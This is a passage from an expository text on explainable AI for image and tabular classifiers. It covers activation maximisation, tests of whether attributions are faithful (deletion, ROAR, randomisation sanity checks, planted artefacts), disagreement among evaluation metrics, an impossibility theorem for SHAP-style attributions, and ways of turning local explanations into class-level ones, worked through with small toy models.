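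We can apply the formula to the small model, using the earlier SHAP data, where x₁ and x₂ are independently 0 or 1 and x₃ equals x₂. With β = 0.5, 72 per cent of samples are (1, 1, 1), 16 per cent are (1, 0, 0), and each of the other two inputs makes up 6 per cent. As β grows, nearly all the samples become (1, 1, 1). A moderate β therefore produces inputs with weaker evidence as well as the strongest, but also some that score zero. Because x₃ always equals x₂ in the data, it does in the samples too, so drawing more of them cannot reveal that the model ignores x₃.

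Zhou and colleagues applied the method to features inside the vision model DINOv3, not to class scores. Two earlier methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, target classes by steering a diffusion model with text prompts. Zhou and colleagues object that prompts create a bottleneck, because a texture with no name is hard to request in words. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) returns to gradient ascent, but uses it to visualise the features of a diffusion model itself.

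### Finding a cue that no test image contains

Activation maximisation can generate a cue that appears in none of the available test images. If the horse test photographs had contained no source tags, saliency maps of them could not have shown that the older classifier relied on the tag.

A fourth feature added to the small model shows the advantage in numbers:

s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂ + 10 max(0, x₄ − 0.5)

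Let x₄ stand for the tag, and suppose it is zero in all the test data. The score's gradient with respect to x₄ is zero at every test input, so a counterfactual search that follows gradients never changes it. SHAP and occlusion also give x₄ zero, because its value is the same in the input and the baseline. Activation maximisation starts x₄ at a random value between 0 and 1. Half the time that value is above 0.5, and the search then raises x₄ to 1, which adds 5 points to the score, as much as the other features can provide together. Five random starts would all miss the tag only about 3 per cent of the time, but a search that always started from zeros, as Simonyan and colleagues' did, would miss it every time.

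A generated image can also separate cues that always occur together in photographs. If a unit responds to photographs of lawn mowers on grass, the photographs alone do not show whether the grass matters. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues generated an image for the "lawn mower" class that included grass, and they took this as a sign that the classifier had also learned the context. The grass is weaker evidence than it seems, because it may have come from the generator. Removing the grass and measuring the score again would show whether it affects the classifier's response.

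A generated image can suggest a fault in the network even if it does not represent the whole class. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) noticed a face in the image for "academic gown" and a much fainter one in the image for "mortarboard". They predicted that the network would mistake mortarboards for gowns when a face was present, and photographs they then collected supported the prediction.

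Even their search depended partly on data, since they chose its random transformations by comparing the results with training photographs of goldfish. Generators and VITAL rely far more on real images. Someone who has the model but none of its training data can still use the simpler penalties and random shifts, but will usually get rougher images.

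## Whether the explanation reflects what the model does

A generated image, a heatmap or a counterfactual can look convincing and still misdescribe the model. How easy the error is to detect depends on what kind of claim the explanation makes. Running the model once on the altered input is enough to refute a false counterfactual, but no single run can refute a SHAP value. Researchers have therefore developed tests for attributions, which often give conflicting results.

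### What would refute each kind of explanation

The model should classify a counterfactual sample differently from the original, and a single run can check this. In the small model, s = 2x₁ + 3x₁x₂, the counterfactual (0.5, 1, 1) scores 2.5, just low enough to leave class C. Confirming that no closer input changes the class requires a search, although finding one that does is enough to disprove it. For an adversarial sample, the user also needs a person or a trusted label to confirm that the true class has stayed the same.

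An activation-maximisation image is meant to score highly, and running the model on it once confirms the score. No input can score above 5 in the small model, but in a deep network nobody can rule out that some other image would score higher.

A gradient map is meant to show how fast the score changes with each input. At (1, 1, 1) the gradient entry for x₁ is 5, so lowering x₁ by 0.01 should lower the score by 0.05, and it does. LIME is meant to approximate the score over a wider neighbourhood. With slopes of 5 and 3, it predicts a score of 4.2 at (0.9, 0.9, 1), and the model gives 4.23. At (0.5, 0.5, 1) the same slopes predict 1, but the model gives 1.75, so the explanation is accurate near the input and poor further away.

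Removing x₁ lowers the score by 5 if x₂ is present and by 2 if x₂ is absent. SHAP gives x₁ the average, 3.5, although removing x₁ never changes the score by that amount. Recomputing the average checks only the software's arithmetic. A user can also check that the values add up to 5, but the useless attribution (0, 0, 5) passes that check too. To test whether an attribution describes the model, an evaluator first has to decide what it predicts about the model's behaviour.

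### Deletion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity

Most tests of attributions remove features and measure how the score responds. In a deletion test, the evaluator removes them in order of importance, starting with the most important. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, summarise the result as

Del = (1/L) Σ s(xₖ)

where xₖ is the input without its k most important features, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L. A low average means that the score fell quickly, which counts in the explanation's favour. In the small model, removing x₁ first and setting it to zero brings the score to 0 at once, so the average is 0. Removing x₃, then x₁, then x₂ gives scores of 5, 0 and 0, an average of 1.67. The test uses only the order of the features, so it can't separate SHAP's (3.5, 1.5, 0) from gradient times input's (5, 3, 0).

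Comprehensiveness and sufficiency apply to a rationale, a set R of features that an explanation singles out as important. DeYoung and colleagues proposed both for text classifiers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them in this way:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

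Here s is the probability of the predicted class. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the important features should lower s. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because the important features alone should keep s about the same. An evaluator can turn an attribution into a rationale by taking its top few features.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model's score is x₁ + x₂, capped at 1, plus 0.5x₃, and all three features equal 1, so the score is 1.5. The rationale {x₁} has a sufficiency of 0.5 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because x₂ alone keeps the capped sum at 1 when x₁ is removed. The rationale {x₃} has a sufficiency of 1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.5. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, so {x₁} ranks first on sufficiency and {x₃} ranks first on comprehensiveness.

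Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The evaluator chooses a distribution, draws a change I from it, and subtracts I from the input. φ·I is the drop in the score that the attribution φ predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. A low value is good. The errors below are for the small model at (1, 1, 1), with removed features set to zero.

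| Removed | Actual drop | SHAP predicts | Squared error | Gradient times input predicts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Which method looks better depends on which removals the evaluator chooses. Only gradient times input is perfect when features are removed one at a time, and only SHAP is perfect when both are removed together. In a mixture, gradient times input does better only if more than four-fifths of the removals are single ones. If the three removals in the table are equally likely, the average error is 1.5 for SHAP and 3 for gradient times input. The attribution (4, 2, 0) has a lower average error than either, at 1, although it doesn't add up to the score.

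Removing features one after another can also mislead when either of two features is enough on its own for the model's prediction. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a deletion test then treats the first feature it removes as useless, because the model's score stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues cite work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that a metric's scores depended heavily on whether they removed pixels by replacing them with zeros or with random noise.

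### Removing pixels and retraining the network

A photograph with most of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in an ordinary network's training data, so the network's score may fall because the picture is unusual and not because evidence is missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on greyed-out photographs.

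In the ROAR (remove and retrain) test, researchers computed an attribution for every training and test image and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch on the altered images and recorded their accuracy, which should fall most when the attribution has found the most important pixels. They repeated this for 18 ways of estimating importance, removing between 10 and 90 per cent of the pixels, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. As controls, they used a random ranking and an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

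Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. Classic SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps, did worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random. One squares each noisy map before averaging, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the maps instead of the mean.

Hooker and colleagues also tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, the model's accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features, or 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

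ROAR's weakness is that it tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the explanation. Suppose x₃ always equals x₂ in the training data. The small model's score at (1, 1, 1) falls by 3 without x₂, but a retrained model can use x₃ instead and do just as well. ROAR would then count x₂ as unimportant. Zhou and colleagues make this objection. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because they think it measures which features are informative in the data rather than which ones a given model uses.

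Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature is removed, so they measure it at several levels of removal. They also argue that when accuracy does fall, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. This is a fair defence of a good result, but a bad result is harder to interpret, because redundancy in photographs could keep accuracy high even if the map were correct.

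The grey areas can also leak information. If a map outlines a dog precisely, removing the bright pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, and Gevaert and colleagues note that a retrained network can learn from the hole's shape or position. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias in ROAR towards blurry maps. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also suggests this bias. On CIFAR-10's small images, accuracy held until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a SHAP variant for deep networks. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did slightly better than the method the paper proposed. Smoothing the new method's maps removed the difference, although it added no information about the network.

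### Randomising the network

Another kind of test changes the model instead of the input. If a saliency map stays the same when the network's weights change, it can't be showing what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based two tests on this idea. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working down from the output layer, and compared each new map with the original. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

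"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the tests to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and to smaller networks for pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially as more layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed. Those maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for "bird", so someone judging the maps by eye would probably not notice the failure.

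For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison included the sign of each value, as the small model can illustrate. Suppose new random weights change the formula to −x₁ + 4x₁x₂. At (1, 0, 1), gradient times input changes from (2, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0). A heatmap of absolute values would look the same as before, with x₁ bright and the rest dark, because multiplying by the input gives zero wherever the input is zero. A heatmap of signed values would show the change. In the Inception network, the shape of the bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar, but the correlation between the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

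Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images can decide the outcome. If a picture contains only a digit, a random network's map may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight, and a trained network's map should highlight it too. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method works properly.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks to separate these possibilities, in which the correct map would look different from a random network's. In one, they paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a network to name only the object that belonged to the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted only the relevant photograph for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. In another task, a network had to detect whether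 the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the guided backpropagation map again differed clearly from a random network's. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method whose results don't depend on the model, but they conclude that guided backpropagation's do, and that the test may be too weak to separate the methods people use.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test and a removal test favoured different methods. For three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest attributions, one after another, and measured how far the prediction fell. On this removal test, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better than plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation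 test favoured those three gradient methods instead.

The first of their two reasons is that noisy maps score well. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps partly by structural similarity, which depends on how far two images vary together, and two maps of pure random noise don't vary together. A method can therefore improve its result just by being noisy, as plain gradients are.

The second reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. The lower layers still respond strongly to a hat and weakly to a plain lake, and the layers above can't recover details that the lower ones have discarded. Binder and colleagues prove that strong activations tend to stay influential when random weights replace the learned ones above them. By their formula, if the activations in one group are at least five times as large as those in another group of equal number, the weaker group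 has at most about a 6 per cent chance of contributing more. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, one such network, the class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay partly the same.

Five of the paper's six authors had helped to develop relevance propagation, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise does not depend on that. They recommend using the test only as pass or fail. This limits what the original results show, since most methods in use pass in at least some form.

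*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues ran a similar test on BERT, a language model, after giving it random weights. They ran 300 film-review sentences through it and trained a simple classifier on its internal activations. The classifier predicted whether a sentence was positive more accurately than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

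Such a classifier is not one of the four families, but the proposed safeguard applies to all of them. It is to run the explanation method on a randomised copy of the network and report only what goes beyond the result for that copy. Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar". They say the deeper problem is that many different explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, and that no amount of data of the same kind will distinguish between them.

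### Planting a known answer

None of these tests compares an explanation with a correct answer. The small model allows such a comparison because anyone can read its formula, and Zhou and colleagues made a similar one possible for full-sized networks. They used photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about a bird predicted its label. They then added an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a shift in hue, to every picture with one of the two labels. A network could achieve high accuracy only by using the artefact, so the researchers knew where a faithful map should be bright.

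Earlier attempts had left out the random labels. In one that Zhou and colleagues checked, dogs always appeared against one type of background and birds against another, and the researchers assumed that an accurate network must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also be highly accurate when shown only the animals, so a map that highlighted the dog might have been right.

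They also counted a region as correct if an artefact could have appeared there, even in pictures that had none. Suppose only pictures with the first label have a watermark in the corner. A network may assign the second label because the corner is empty, and a map that highlights the empty corner is then accurate.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, each on a random pair of species and a random type of artefact, and 70 of them exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on those networks, and SHAP did best. When the correct region covered 40 per cent of the picture, SHAP assigned it 69 per cent of the total attribution on average. A random map would assign it 40 per cent and a perfect map almost 100, so SHAP was slightly less than halfway from random to perfect. No method came close to 100 per cent consistently, and the results varied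 with the type of artefact. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

This is stronger evidence than a deletion test provides, because the target does not depend on how the evaluator removes pixels. But the situation was unusual, since the artefact was the only thing worth learning. A network that combines several real features might be easier or harder to explain. The result is still discouraging for someone who wants to use a heatmap to rule out an unknown artefact, because even a strong and simple cue received only part of the attribution.

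### Testing the metrics themselves

Selbæk and Hammer planted known faults in the explanations instead of known cues in the data, damaging an explanation by a measured amount and checking whether each of six metrics scored it worse. Infidelity failed this test when the explanation's numbers were shuffled. The small model illustrates one way this could happen. If the evaluator always removes all the features together, infidelity depends only on the sum of the attributions, so (1.5, 0, 3.5) scores as well as (3.5, 1.5, 0).

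Two other metrics, complexity and sparseness, gave damaged explanations better scores than intact ones. Complexity uses entropy to measure how widely an attribution spreads over the features, and a lower value is supposed to be better. The SHAP attribution (3.5, 1.5, 0) has an entropy of 0.61. Deleting the value for x₂ reduces the entropy to 0, although the attribution now omits a feature that the model's score depends on. Complexity and sparseness are meant to measure brevity rather than accuracy, so an evaluator who averages them with faithfulness metrics may favour damaged explanations.

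Selbæk and Hammer also checked their own metric, which rebuilds the model's predictions from the explanation. The metric turns the SHAP and LIME values into smooth curves, and the smoothing might have produced the good results. To test this, they smoothed the model's own predictions in the same way, without using any explanation. The resulting curves did worse than those from every explanation method, so the explanations contributed something.

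The largest comparison of metrics, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), scored 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations altogether. Eleven of the metrics were supposed to measure faithfulness. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether these eleven metrics agreed on its rank significantly more than random rankings would. They repeated the test for each of the nine pairings of three networks with three image datasets.

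| Method | Share of combinations where the faithfulness metrics agreed more than random rankings |
|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 100% |
| KernelSHAP | 78% |
| Plain gradient | 67% |
| LIME | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 33% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 22% |
| Occlusion | 0% |
| Average | 44% |

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines drawn from the data. It also ranked highest overall, although none of the 18 earlier comparisons that Klein and colleagues reviewed had included it. A high figure in the table means only that the metrics agree, possibly on a low rank. A researcher who picked a single metric could have reported almost any rank for occlusion.

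Researchers commonly pick a few metrics and average their scores. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the explanation methods on each, and comparing the ranks. This reduces the influence of one odd metric, but it can't correct faults that the metrics share, such as any caused by removing parts of the input, which many of them do. Klein and colleagues also tested the noise-averaging methods that had done well in ROAR and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness.

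Gevaert and colleagues compared a similar range of metrics on eight image datasets. They found that the metrics measured different properties and that a method's result on one dataset did not reliably predict its result on another. DeepSHAP did not always do better than DeepLIFT, although it has a stronger theoretical basis and takes more computation. Gevaert and colleagues advise testing several methods on the user's own network and data before choosing one. This is sensible, but the user still has to decide which metric to trust when the metrics disagree.

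### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Some failures would remain even with a perfect metric. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to learn how a model behaves near an input, for instance whether raising a credit score would raise the chance of a loan. It proves that if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are, and the class of possible models is rich enough, the user cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing.

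A complete method's attributions add up to the score minus the average score over the baseline. Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature to get the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also requires two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. A black image usually meets the baseline requirement, as does a training set with at least one example outside the neighbourhood. Second, the models must be able to represent enough piecewise linear functions, which are built from straight segments, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can.

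The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a sum of one-feature functions, where completeness and linearity together fix the attribution of feature j:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The formula does not include the function's slope at the input. Someone can therefore choose any behaviour near the input and still get any attribution they want by changing the function farther away. The following three models each have one feature, with an input of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.

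| Model | Between 0 and 0.4 | From 0.4 upwards | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rises from 0 to 0.8 | 2x, rising | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | rises from 0 to 1.2 | 2 − 2x, falling | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | falls from 3 to 0.8 | 2x, rising | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The feature has the same attribution in models A and B, but increasing it raises one model's score and lowers the other's. Models A and C behave identically around 0.5, but their attributions have opposite signs.

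Suppose the user sees an attribution of 1 and must say whether the score is rising or falling. Any rule the user follows must treat A and B alike, because their attributions are the same. If the rule answers "falling" with probability h, it is right about B with probability h and about A with probability 1 − h. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user tossed a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that uncountably many pairs of models cause this problem.

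They apply the result to two common tasks, advising someone which way to change a feature and checking whether a model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore. They cite researchers studying clinical trials who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is not valid in general. Shapley values can also mislead in Kumar and colleagues' one-feature example, where a large positive value coincided with the maximum score, and in Huang and Marques-Silva's small classifiers, where relevance is defined differently.

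The theorem is about the worst case, and training may seldom produce a network like model B. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the methods also fail on average over a family of polynomial models, and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. A user who knows more about the model, such as that its score never falls as income rises, may still do better than chance. For linear models, the attributions identify the behaviour correctly. Plain gradients fall outside the theorem because they aren't complete, and they are reliable for sufficiently small changes.

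The theorem also doesn't contradict what SHAP computes. For both A and B, an attribution of 1 correctly gives the difference between the scores at 0.5 and at 0. It is a mistake to use that attribution to predict how the score would change if the feature moved from 0.5.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with the feature changed. In the example, two runs are enough, since model A scores 0.98 at 0.49 and 1.02 at 0.51, while model B scores 1.02 and 0.98. A counterfactual search already works this way. This works only for a definite question, so the user has to specify the feature, the range of changes and the behaviour of interest in advance.

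According to a theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated.

### Choosing a test to suit the use

Shanklin and colleagues offer a reason why the metrics disagree. They take faithfulness to mean that an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour, but this doesn't specify which behaviour matters. A faithfulness metric specifies it through the choice of which changed inputs to compare with the original, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results into one number.

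Infidelity, for example, compares the input with versions that differ by a random change I. Its penalty is the squared difference between the predicted and actual drops in the model's output, averaged over those changes. The reversal between SHAP and gradient times input in the small model came entirely from the choice of comparisons, since the penalty and the averaging stayed the same. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it replaces the model as well as the inputs.

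If they are right, no single metric is correct, and evaluators should justify each choice by how the explanation will be used. For the small model, (5, 3, 0) suits someone who will change one feature at a time, because it predicts the effect of single removals, while (3.5, 1.5, 0) suits someone who has to account for the whole difference from the baseline, because its values add up to that difference. Shanklin and colleagues mention other researchers who doubted that faithfulness was a sensible goal at all, at least for networks that process graphs. The small model gives little support to that view, because each attribution accurately describes a definite property of the model.

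A flexible standard also risks letting a company choose a metric that makes its explanations look good. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge earlier warnings that ambiguity lets providers select explanations that are hard to contest. Their safeguard is to require the company to state its choices and justify them by reference to the setting.

Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which have to list the principal reasons. A US bank had proposed ranking possible notices of a fixed length by the average Shapley value of their reasons, computed with a fixed baseline. They conclude that the form of the notice and the rules behind it justify some of the choices in this procedure and leave others unresolved.

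The small model shows why those choices can matter. Suppose class C means that a loan is refused, and a notice tells the applicant that the reasons were x₁ and x₂, with SHAP values of 3.5 and 1.5. If she took 1.5 as the effect of reducing x₂ to zero, she would expect a score of 3.5, which is still a refusal, but the model would give her a score of 2 and approve the loan.

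## How far explanations of single inputs extend to a class

A refusal notice explains one decision. Its reasons may not apply to the next applicant, because a model can have several ways of putting an input in the same class. The following model has exactly two:

s = max(4x₁, 5x₂)

The score s is the larger of the two terms, and the model again assigns an input to class C when s is above 2.5. An input is therefore in the class if x₁ is above 0.625 or x₂ is above 0.5.

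### What one explanation leaves open

| Input | Score | SHAP, baseline of zeros | Gradient | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0.625, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 5 | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) |
| (1, 1) | 5 | (2, 3) | (0, 5) | (0.625, 0.5) |

Each entry is correct for its input, but someone who saw only the explanations for (1, 0) could wrongly conclude that class C depends on x₁ alone. A model with the formula 4x₁ and no second route into the class would produce the same attribution, gradient and counterfactual there. At (1, 1), SHAP attributes the output to both features, but a model that adds them, 2x₁ + 3x₂, would also have attributions of (2, 3), and that model would exclude (1, 0) from the class.

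SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals give local explanations because each starts from one input. Simonyan and colleagues, for example, define a saliency map for one image and one class. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of saliency maps for two cat photographs, where the ears are brighter in one map than in the other. Neither map shows how much ears matter to the class "cat" in general, so the viewer has to go through the pictures one by one.

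A baseline distribution brings other inputs into the calculation, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The marginal SHAP values for (1, 0) are (1.5, −1). The −1 shows that x₂ affects the score, but not that x₂ is enough on its own to put an input in the class. The model 2 + 2x₁ − x₂ + 4x₁x₂ has the same SHAP values at (1, 0), but it puts (0, 1) outside the class.

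A local explanation can also point to the wrong route for the input itself. *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes "local traps", which occur when a score has several peaks and the steepest direction near an input does not lead to another class. At (0.4, 0.3) the two-route model scores 1.6 and its gradient is (4, 0). A search that follows the gradient raises x₁ by 0.225 to reach the boundary, although raising x₂ by 0.2 would be enough.

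### Maps that hardly change with the class

A saliency map should at least be specific to the class it explains. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this by making two maps of each photograph, one for each of the network's two highest-scoring classes. They then measured the overlap between the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in each map. Two random selections of that size would share about 5 per cent of their pixels. The test was lenient, since a method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50 per cent. The results below are for networks trained on ImageNet.

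| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The first five methods all weight a network's inner feature maps, and CASE is the paper's own proposal. DenseNet's good results depended on which layer the maps came from. When Williamson and colleagues used its final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

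Some overlap between the maps for the two highest-scoring classes is reasonable, because the classes may be two breeds of terrier, with the evidence for both on the same dog. *There and Back Again* (2020) instead compared maps for the most and least likely classes. On a VGG network, the two Grad-CAM maps were negatively correlated, so Grad-CAM responds to the choice of class, though it may still fail to separate classes with similar scores.

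Guided backpropagation does worse. *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used photographs that contained objects from several classes, so accurate maps for different classes should have highlighted different objects. After the experimenters reduced each map to bright and dark pixels, the maps for any two classes agreed on almost every pixel. *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation* (2021) found that guided backpropagation's maps for "bull mastiff" and "tiger cat" looked nearly the same.

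The way software displays a map can hide differences in gradient size. If a rival class D has a score of 2x₁, the gradients for C and D at (1, 0) are (4, 0) and (2, 0), but the software usually scales each map to its own maximum, so the two look identical.

CASE tries to keep only what distinguishes a class from its rivals. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class, then removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction:

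γ⊥ = γ − (γ·γ̄ / ‖γ̄‖²) γ̄

Here γ is the target's gradient and γ̄ is the rivals' average. CASE applies the formula at an inner layer, but the arithmetic is the same for input features. In the earlier three-feature model, class C had a gradient of (5, 3, 0) and its rival 4x₁ had (4, 0, 0). The formula leaves (0, 3, 0), which removes x₁ even though increasing it raises C's score faster than the rival's. A similar loss may explain why, on VGG, hiding the brightest 5 per cent of pixels lowered the network's confidence less with CASE's maps (0.132 on average) than with LayerCAM's (0.154).

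### Averaging attributions over many inputs

The usual way to turn SHAP into a global explanation is to average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset. If the data for the two-route model contain (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, the averages are (2, 2.5). A model with the formula 2x₁ + 2.5x₂ has the same averages if (1, 1) is the only member of class C in its data. The importance scores therefore don't show whether class C requires both features, as in the second model, or just one of them, as in the first.

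Averaging the signed values loses more information, because positive and negative contributions cancel. With the baseline distribution used above, the marginal values are (1.5, −1) at (1, 0) and (−0.5, 2) at (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't match the values at either input.

A SHAP summary plot keeps the individual values. Each feature has a row containing a dot for each input, placed by its SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. For the two-route model, the row for x₁ has dots at 0 and 4, and the row for x₂ has dots at 0 and 5. The plot doesn't show which dots belong to the same input, so the additive model 4x₁ + 5x₂ would produce an identical plot from the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

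Researchers also use average SHAP values to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove that this can fail even when a feature's value is zero for every input in the data. Their example uses data that lie on a ring, but four points are enough to show the problem. Suppose the data are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally common, and the model is

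s = x₁(1 − 4x₂²)

The score equals x₁ at all four points, but the marginal SHAP value of x₁ is zero at each of them, and the whole attribution goes to x₂. This is because marginal SHAP also runs the model on combinations that never occur, such as (1, 1), where the score is −3. The scores on these combinations exactly offset the effect of x₁ in the real data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values. The shuffled data include points such as (1, 1), where x₁ has a SHAP value of −2, so its average is no longer zero. They prove that a feature with a small average on shuffled data has little effect on the model, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP's estimates. The proof only justifies discarding features with small averages. A large average may come entirely from combinations of feature values that never occur in practice.

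Averaging is even less informative for images, because an object's position varies from one image to the next. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of the ship heatmaps highlighted only the centre of the image.

### Clustering heatmaps and attributions

Clustering keeps different routes apart instead of blending them. Lapuschkin and colleagues' method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), starts by computing a relevance map for every image of interest and shrinking the maps to the same small size. It then groups similar maps and uses the gaps between successive eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how well the groups separate, to find how many distinct groups there are. A person examines a few maps from each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,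 Clever Hans* (2026) gives a formula for the similarity of two maps:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the maps and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 2, the two-route model's attributions (4, 0) and (0, 5) have a similarity of 0.006. The attributions for the inputs (1, 0) and (0.8, 0), which enter the class by the same route, have a similarity of 0.92. Clustering would therefore recover both routes.

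When Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the classifier that relied on source tags in horse pictures, it sorted the relevance maps into four clusters. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two both highlighted the tag, one in portrait-format pictures and the other in landscape-format pictures. SpRAy had split a single cue across two clusters, probably because the tag's position depended on the shape of the picture. The number of clusters is therefore not a reliable count of the cues a model uses.

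The reproducibility study also tested SpRAy on handwritten zeros, half of them coloured red, while all the other digits were white. The maps formed two clear clusters, one for recognition by colour and one for recognition by shape.

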